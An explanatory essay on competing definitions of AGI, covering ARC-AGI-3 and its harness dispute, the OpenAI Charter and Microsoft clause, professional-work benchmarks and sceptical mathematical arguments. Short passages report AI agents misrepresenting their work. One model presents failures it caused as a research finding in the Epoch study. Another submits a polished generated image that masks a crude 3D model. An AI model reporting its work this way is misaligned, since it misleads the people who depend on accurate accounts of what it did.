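If two systems reach the same skill at the same task and one needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience combined, that one gets half the credit, other things being equal. If the test only repeats the training, even a perfect performance gets no credit, because the difficulty of generalisation is zero.

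This formula cannot be calculated exactly either, because it also depends on finding shortest programs. Chollet offers it as a guide for designing tests and says that other definitions may be valid for other purposes. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet also grants that skill is the right thing to measure when a developer wants only the skill. For example, a hospital that needs software to read X-rays has no reason to care how many X-rays the software was trained on.

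### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's 2019 paper included a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The solver works out the rule and draws the result for a new grid, with three attempts to get every cell right. To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, the puzzles use no words or learned symbols. They assume only knowledge that psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist, that some objects pursue goals, and that objects can be counted.

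Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize to run the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the originals. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

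ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress also came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. Developers can have a model generate and solve millions of such puzzles, check the answers, and train it on the reasoning that succeeded. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles written as grids of numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but the prompt had not mentioned it.

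ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, therefore has a different format. It consists of 135 small video games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should win. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to work out what these actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private and made them different from the 25 public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

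ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished every level of each game. It tried each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco and kept those that met this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which are the easier ones. They add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of twelve finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) put the average tester's score on the public games at 48%, using the scoring method described below.

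### How the action-efficiency score works

A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system doesn't lose points for thinking longer between them. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs, as in Chollet's definition.

For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. The baseline is the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed that level. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

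Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. A system takes 10 actions on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth.

1. Levels 1 and 2 each score (10/10)² = 100%.
2. Levels 3 and 4 each score (10/20)² = 25%.
3. Level 5 scores 0.
4. The game score is (1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 32%.

Without the squaring, the two slow levels would have scored 50% each and the game 43%. A system that needed 100 actions on a level would score 1%, so finding the solution by trying everything earns almost nothing. A system that doesn't finish the last level cannot score more than 10/15, or 67%, on the game, however efficient it is on the first four. It can earn up to 115% on a level by beating the baseline, which makes up for a weak level elsewhere but cannot raise the game score above that limit. The final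 score is the average over all the games.

The baseline was stricter at launch, when it was the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained. ARC Prize soon changed it to the median because the old baseline could depend on one lucky early choice. ARC Prize estimated that this change and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by about half a percentage point, too little to explain any changes in results later in the year.

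### Results from March to November 2026

At the launch, the best models scored close to zero, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better that spring, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite having a wrong theory of what clicking did. It took this success as confirmation and never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule.

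By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, but the company argued that this was misleadingly low because ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes, and the harness dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that it used no provider's special settings so that it could compare models fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

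When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on 55 private games at six settings of reasoning effort, along with the costs (rounded to the nearest $100):

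| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Gap in points | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
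| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two figures usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different rows. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and more than 80 at the low one. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and very little in the other. Astra scored higher in the other harness with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with the most, and the better scores also cost less.

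Publicity for Astra often compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. This is still an eightfold improvement in under two months. The Provider Adapter is arguably the better comparison with people, because people remember their reasoning from one action to the next. It also contains no advice about the games. Earlier in the year, researchers at Duke University had built a harness with a few public games in mind, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's score of nearly 100% across 55 unseen games is much harder to attribute to help from the harness's designers, although whether to credit the model or the whole system remains a matter of definition.

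In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, which makes it harder to beat. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand a game, they usually play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

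Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. In March, TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported a limit of $10,000 per test run. Knoop defended the limit by arguing that an AGI would not be useful if it cost a fortune to do an hour of human work. Every run in the table cost more than this limit. Chollet's formula leaves out the cost of computing, though he suggests that one could add it.

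Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists three near-perfect scores for November:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 97.72% | Not listed, probably Provider Adapter |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 99.09% | Not listed, probably Provider Adapter |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 100.00% | Not listed, probably Provider Adapter |

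The list gives one score per model. GPT-6's score of 99.95% fits its Provider Adapter result, not its Standard one, so the November scores are probably Provider Adapter results too. Some models that do well on the older puzzles fail at the games. Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

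ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In September it wrote that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by its measure of action efficiency, but added that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. One reason it gave was that the benchmark's games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and so do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The other was that, as it had said at launch, saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

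The record mostly supports that recollection. The launch announcement contains no such warning, but the technical paper calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that will need new versions of the test. On launch day Knoop said that work on a fourth version had begun and a fifth was planned. He also said that the field could declare AGI when ARC Prize ran out of gaps to test. Chollet had taken the same position in December 2024, when o3 did well on the first test. "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

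But ARC Prize had also encouraged people to expect more from the test. While the games were still in development, it promised on its *ARC-AGI-3* page that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" once a system matches humans' learning efficiency. It opened its study of human players with the words "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human" and called the data a "receipt" showing that AGI had not arrived. Readers of those pages could reasonably have expected ARC Prize to announce the arrival of AGI in September.

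The charge of moving the goalposts is therefore mostly wrong, since the warnings came before the result. It is also consistent to treat a low score as evidence against AGI without treating a high score as proof of it. The definition covers every human skill, so a system that cannot learn a simple game fails it, but a system that learns 55 simple games has met only part of it. The weakness of ARC Prize's position is that no score on any test it publishes could ever be enough to establish AGI. Knoop's criterion for AGI is that the designers can no longer think of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines, so it depends partly on how inventive the designers are.

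### What a next test would have to add

ARC Prize says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities. Testing self-improvement would go beyond the series' usual comparison with humans, since people cannot redesign their own brains. Open-ended innovation fits the definition better. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to discover a goal that the designer has already chosen. A harder test would have the player decide what is worth attempting, and its designers would need a way to score the choice.

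Other additions could address the limits of the current games. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes, so the test is a poor measure of skills that take weeks to learn and must then be retained. The rules are also fixed, whereas a real task may involve chance or conditions that change halfway through. Most human learning also involves other people. When ARC Prize invited ideas for games in 2025, it suggested theory of mind and dealing with other agents as possible mechanics. A game in which the player has to learn what a rival believes, and that the belief is false, would test whether a system can learn social skills as efficiently as spatial ones.

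Two requirements that Chollet set in 2019 also remain unmet. A test should come with data showing that success on it predicts success at real tasks, and nobody should be able to practise for it in advance. Keeping the games private prevents a developer from training on the exact questions, but the developer can still generate many games of the same general type, which is how ARC Prize thinks models may have mastered its earlier puzzles. A new format would help for a while. But to measure learning efficiency as Chollet defined it, testers would also need to know what a model had already practised, and for commercial models only the developer can tell them.

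## AGI as doing most paid work

A definition of AGI based on paid work depends only on whether a system's work is good enough to buy. An employer can likewise hire a translator without asking how much practice the translator needed to learn the language. Chollet's definition differs because it depends on how much practice a system needs to learn a skill.

This definition also uses tasks that already exist in the labour market, such as roofing, tax advice and nursing, while people using other definitions have to invent a list. The people who pay for the results have good reason to judge them strictly. Whether machines can do most jobs matters to almost everyone who lives on a wage, including people with no interest in what intelligence is.

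The list leaves out everything people do for free, including things that take a good deal of intelligence, such as raising their own children.

### The employment test and the OpenAI Charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people mistake it for a human in conversation. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes Nilsson's requirement that programs be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The fraction of these jobs they could do would measure progress. Sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a program would need a body to pass the whole test. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, rates the test as harder than making coffee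 in an unfamiliar house or earning a university degree.

Nilsson's fraction can rise gradually, whereas OpenAI's definition sets a threshold with three conditions. The company's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".

The first is autonomy. A model that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct may save hours, but the lawyer still does part of the job. The word "highly" presumably allows some supervision, since most employees are supervised too.

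The second is outperforming people. Nilsson requires only that machines be able to do the jobs, while the Charter requires them to do the jobs better than people. It doesn't specify which people, or whether a lower price counts. A machine translation that is slightly worse than a professional's but costs a thousandth as much could still win most of the customers.

The third condition, "most economically valuable work", could mean more than half of all jobs, hours worked or wages paid. Counting wages instead of hours gives more weight to surgeons and less to cleaners. The Charter makes no exception for physical work. The list of valuable work also changes as machines improve, because people soon earn little from a task that a machine does cheaply. Machines that nobody calls intelligent, such as tractors, have taken over most of the farm labour that occupied most Americans in 1800. A fair test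 therefore has to specify which year's jobs it covers.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article from Huxiu on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, recounts OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which first invested in 2019. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology. The clause was meant to keep a single company from owning something that OpenAI had promised would benefit everyone. But the contract did not clearly define AGI, and OpenAI stood to gain from its own board's declaration.

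According to Huxiu, the 2023 investment round added a second trigger: Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's systems could generate profits of around $100 billion. Profit is easier to verify than general intelligence. But the figure has little to do with the Charter's three conditions, since a company can make a large profit from software that needs constant supervision and does only one kind of work.

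When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, and the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, but the panel would still have needed a standard to apply. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they removed the AGI trigger. Huxiu reports that Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its revenue share until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

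In the same month OpenAI published new principles that put less weight on a future AGI than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). By September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was calling AGI a "mission concept" with no contractual trigger attached, as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Huxiu declines to infer a motive from this sequence, which is reasonable, since companies renegotiate contracts for many reasons. A fixed date of 2032 does have a practical advantage, because the two companies could have spent years in court over whether AGI had arrived.

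### Why tests of professional work disagree

In autumn 2025, two tests of AI at professional work gave very different impressions of its ability. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of cases. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the best AI agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard.

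GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. Each takes an expert about seven hours on average. The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled results, one of them by a person. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable habits, such as Grok occasionally referring to itself by name.

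The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, most of which the researchers bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. The work includes architecture, animation, game development and audio production. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours, and together the projects were worth about $144,000. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work. In 2025 the decision was often easy, because some agents delivered corrupt files or made eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

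Much of the gap between the two results probably exists because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. Agents also did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts on the Remote Labor Index, but few of its projects were like that. Many required an agent to look at a building or play a game and notice what was wrong, which the agents did badly. In GDPval, the model also gets everything it needs in one precise request. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what the task is often takes effort at work, and models did worse when given less context.

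Both results are now old. GDPval scores were rising roughly linearly in 2025, so current models have probably passed 47.6%, but OpenAI did not include the test in its published results for GPT-6 Astra. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported newer Remote Labor Index scores: 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 (about 38 of the 240 projects), 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

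Better harnesses contributed to the rise. Each agent now works on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticises its work until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Even so, the Center for AI Safety judged that none of the three Fable 5 projects it displayed would pass as finished work. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it, although the 3D model it built was crude and untextured.

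An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch this, and automated judges often miss such problems. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. Agents on the index were also no less successful on the projects that had taken people longest, which doesn't support the assumption behind time-horizon forecasts that longer jobs are harder for AI.

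### AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam

Two other tests give higher scores. Agents' Last Exam covers 55 non-physical occupations, and more than 300 experts helped to build it. In an announcement quoted in the newsletter *AI #172*, the computer scientist Dawn Song explains that each task comes from a project that an expert once completed, rewritten so that it can be graded objectively with no human judges. AutomationBench belongs to Zapier, a company that sells software for automating routine office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists these scores from September 2026:

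| Model | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 41.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 31.4% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 17.4% | 48.7% |

By these figures, Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench. A post reproduced by eChai Ventures gives Sol 28.8% instead, which would make the improvement about 13 points rather than 23. The post also lists Astra's 41.4% as the highest score so far.

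Fable 5 scored 48.7% on Agents' Last Exam and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, although both use real past projects. The two benchmarks differ in their projects and in their grading. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. An exam graded by computer can test only what a computer can check, so it may well be more lenient than a client.

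### AI doing an organisation's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

This does not mean that they could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say that every result would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one experiment, Astra set a limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who checked only whether the report was complete and clearly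 written might not have noticed the mistake.

Making basic charts had already been dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch is a small and unusual employer, so its results are little guide to work such as handling insurance claims. They are still good evidence that models at the top of the general rankings can fall short in a job that consists largely of research, writing and code.

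These are all separate assignments, but many jobs consist of looking after something for months. Huxiu mentions a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and reportedly lost $62,000 in the first four months. The loss alone proves little without a similar shop run by a person for comparison, since many new shops lose money. The late rent and the leave approvals are more informative, because an ordinary manager would be expected to avoid those mistakes.

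### Physical work and the rest of the job

Even a perfect score on every test above would leave much of the economy untested. Workers in the occupations GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year, well under half of all US wages. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, and tested only the digital ones. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management because they involve dealing with clients or colleagues. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is just one of many tasks in most jobs.

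AI is further behind on physical work but improving fast. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tracked five benchmarks of robot control. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of software built specially for robots. Playground reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It projects that the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark within a year, at about $12 each, if the recent pace holds. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, and benchmark tasks are much simpler than a day's work as a roofer's helper.

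### Narrow products and slow adoption

A common objection to economic definitions is that narrow products can make a lot of money. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the best models profitably. Their benchmark therefore covers fields such as chip design, finance and software engineering, and excludes government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when they published the benchmark in early November. If they are right about revenue, an AI company could make more than $100 billion in profit with products that are useless for most jobs.

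This objection is strong against the profit threshold but weak against the Charter, whose definition is based on how much of the world's work a system can do, not how much money it makes. A harder version of the objection is that the Charter refers to "systems", in the plural, so thousands of specialised programs might together outperform people at most work without any one of them being general.

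Mazeika and colleagues offer a partial reply. Electronic calculators replaced the people who used to do sums for a living, but could not do the other jobs those people went on to learn. An AI that could do all current remote work without being tailored to those tasks would probably have general skills and could learn new jobs as they appeared, whereas a collection of specialised programs would need a new program for each one. A test could exclude such a collection by including jobs that did not exist when the systems were built.

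The other objection is that an economy may take decades to use what machines can already do. Patwardhan and colleagues give electricity and computers as examples, since businesses had to change their procedures, and governments their rules, before either spread widely. On this view, AGI would show up in employment figures only long after it arrived. This objection doesn't defeat the Charter's wording either, because "outperform" describes an ability, which a machine can have before anyone buys it.

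But testing ability in advance gives up one attraction of the economic definition, which was that real buyers would judge the results. The judges would again be people imagining that they are clients. Slow adoption may also be a sign that the ability is missing. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores would imply is that work meeting 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch started automating its basic charts once a model could make them reliably. But an AI research group can adopt AI easily, while a hospital with the same evidence might need years of approvals.

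### What would satisfy the Charter

To show that a system met the Charter's definition, a tester would first have to fix a list of jobs, including physical ones, from a particular year and weight each by its share of wages or hours. The system would then do whole jobs over months, with no more supervision than an employee gets. Buyers would compare its work with that of competent professionals, without knowing who had done which. The system would have to do better in jobs that made up more than half of the total wages or hours.

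Matching human work would not be enough to "outperform" it. The 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index and the 47.6% on GDPval both count ties as successes, so the share of work on which the AI did better is probably lower. If "outperform" includes doing equally good work more cheaply, the ties could count, and the threshold would be easier to reach.

Whether AGI in this sense requires robots depends on how much paid work can be done on a computer. If computer work made up 60% of wages, a system without a body would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of that work to pass half of the total. If computer work made up less than half of wages, such a system would fall short even if it outperformed people at all of it.

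## The view that AGI has no usable definition

When Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" in September 2026, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the same month that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Some researchers doubt that anyone could give a good one. They think the concept is too unclear for anyone to show that a company has built AGI, or to check a prediction that one will do so by 2030.

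### Four choices that change the answer

Whether a machine is above or below the human level depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose a system translates passably between any two of a hundred languages. It does better than the median adult, who knows only one or two of them, but worse than a professional translator working in their own languages. No single person has its range, but the world's translators together cover the same languages and translate them better.

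In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) note that people call human intelligence general in two senses. An educated adult can do many everyday things, and humanity as a whole has specialists in everything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. A machine could match a single adult without knowing any plumbing, but to match humanity it would have to be as good as every kind of specialist.

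Anyone defining AGI is just as free to choose the tasks. Minsky's 1970 list included greasing a car. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean doing cognitive tasks, and then doing whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. But many jobs don't divide neatly into thinking and handling. A plumber looking for a leak behind a wall is solving a problem, and gets much of the evidence by feeling for damp and listening to the pipes. A tester who types this evidence into a chatbot has already done part of the job.

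How well an AI performs can also depend on what it is allowed to do. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argue that whether an AI could outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. They think society should not allow this.

Anyone defining AGI also has to decide how often the system must succeed. If a system gets each step of a 20-step job right 99% of the time and never corrects its errors, it will finish without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%, which might be good enough for drafting invitations but not for prescribing drugs. People make mistakes too, so a tester could require a system to fail no more often than they do. This is reasonable, but the tester would again have to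 choose which people to compare it with, and a system that makes fewer mistakes might make worse ones.

Finally, the tester might judge a model alone or with its tools. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that language models were mediocre at chess, but a model able to run code could download a chess engine and beat anyone. A tournament would disqualify a person for using an engine, but an employer who wanted a game analysed might not mind. GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending only on the harness.

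Four groups of people, two lists of tasks, three success rates and two things to test would give 48 definitions (4 × 2 × 3 × 2). Because AI's abilities are so uneven, it could meet some definitions much earlier than others. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that if AI had progressed smoothly, say from mouse to chimp to human, a system might have met them all at roughly the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences in definition.

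More evidence may not settle whether a system is AGI. In 2023 Microsoft researchers said they saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. The paper compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and morality. People keep disagreeing about these because the words praise things as well as describe them, as "intelligent" does.

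### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts the sceptical case into mathematics. Majumdar rejects "human-level" as a standard because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and proposes nine axioms that an AGI must satisfy. Whether a system satisfies them depends on a scoring rule, a budget of resources such as computing time, and a task distribution, which is a set of tasks with a probability that each will come up. The breadth axiom, for example, is

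P(score on a task drawn from *μ* ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *μ* is the task distribution, *θ* is the pass mark and *δ* is the share of tasks the system may fail. The other axioms cover abilities such as learning during a task, combining skills and judging one's own chances of success.

Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can be AGI relative to one distribution of tasks and not to another. Majumdar proves this by picking one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. The system passes a test containing only the first task and fails a test containing only the second. The conclusion is right, but a test with a single task would not measure generality under anyone's definition. Chollet had already said that a test of general intelligence must specify a range of tasks, and Legg and Hutter's formula gives every environment a weight. The theorem is an objection only to people who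 call a system general without saying which tasks they mean.

The second theorem concerns small changes to the tasks. Suppose the standard allows a 5% failure rate and a system passes every task. If somebody replaces 6% of the test with a task the system can't do, it will pass only 94% and no longer qualify. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but the theorem as stated requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. A system that fails 1% of tasks will still meet the breadth axiom after any change that affects up to 4% of the test. A tiny change could disqualify only a system already at the limit.

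Majumdar concludes that predicting a date for AGI is a "category error" unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and how to score them. This is good advice, and a forecaster who follows it has answered the objection that AGI has no usable definition.

### What the undecidability result rules out

Majumdar also proves that AGI is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can examine the code of every possible program and always determine correctly whether it is AGI. This does not rule out finding out whether a particular system is AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to properties that depend on what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly identify every program that has it and every program that doesn't. AGI is a property of this kind. Majumdar infers that an AI cannot reliably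 certify itself, and that any plan for an AI to improve itself by certifying each new version as AGI is "ill-posed".

The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program. This holds even for simple properties, such as adding two numbers correctly, yet programmers can prove that a particular program adds correctly, and people reasonably trust their calculators. Assessing GPT-6 likewise doesn't require a method that works for every program.

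Testers can also settle for strong evidence instead of proof. Majumdar's systems have a limited budget for each task, so every test ends with a result the tester can see. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 tasks at random and a system passes 990. If its true success rate were below 95%, the chance of it passing that many would be less than one in a billion.

Another of Majumdar's own theorems supports this approach. The expected gap between a system's average score on *n* sampled tasks and its true average is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much the system has learned from those tasks. If *I* stays the same, using four times as many tasks halves this limit. If the system has learned nothing from the tasks, the limit is zero, which is a good reason to keep test questions private. An AI that builds its own successor could likewise test it on new tasks without needing a formal proof.

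The evidence covers only tasks like the ones in the sample. A system that answers 990 written exam questions correctly may still be a poor nurse, and adding more exam questions would not reveal this.

### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the word "general". They argue that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, but fairly simple programs play much better than he does, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess. Like Pennachin and Goertzel, they attribute the limits of human thinking to evolution.

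Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the human brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

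They are probably right that people can solve only a small fraction of the problems that mathematicians could invent, but "general" rarely means "unlimited". A general store, for example, doesn't sell everything. Carlsen can also cook a meal, follow a film and comfort a friend, and a chess engine can do none of these. The word "general" was meant to capture that contrast, which holds even if the fraction is small.

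Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that no well-known definition meets all three requirements. They argue that the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general. Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that nobody can assess the Charter's definition, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

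They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over every possible problem. But the problems people care about share regularities that a random sample of all possible problems would not, and a method that exploits those regularities can do well on many of the problems people care about.

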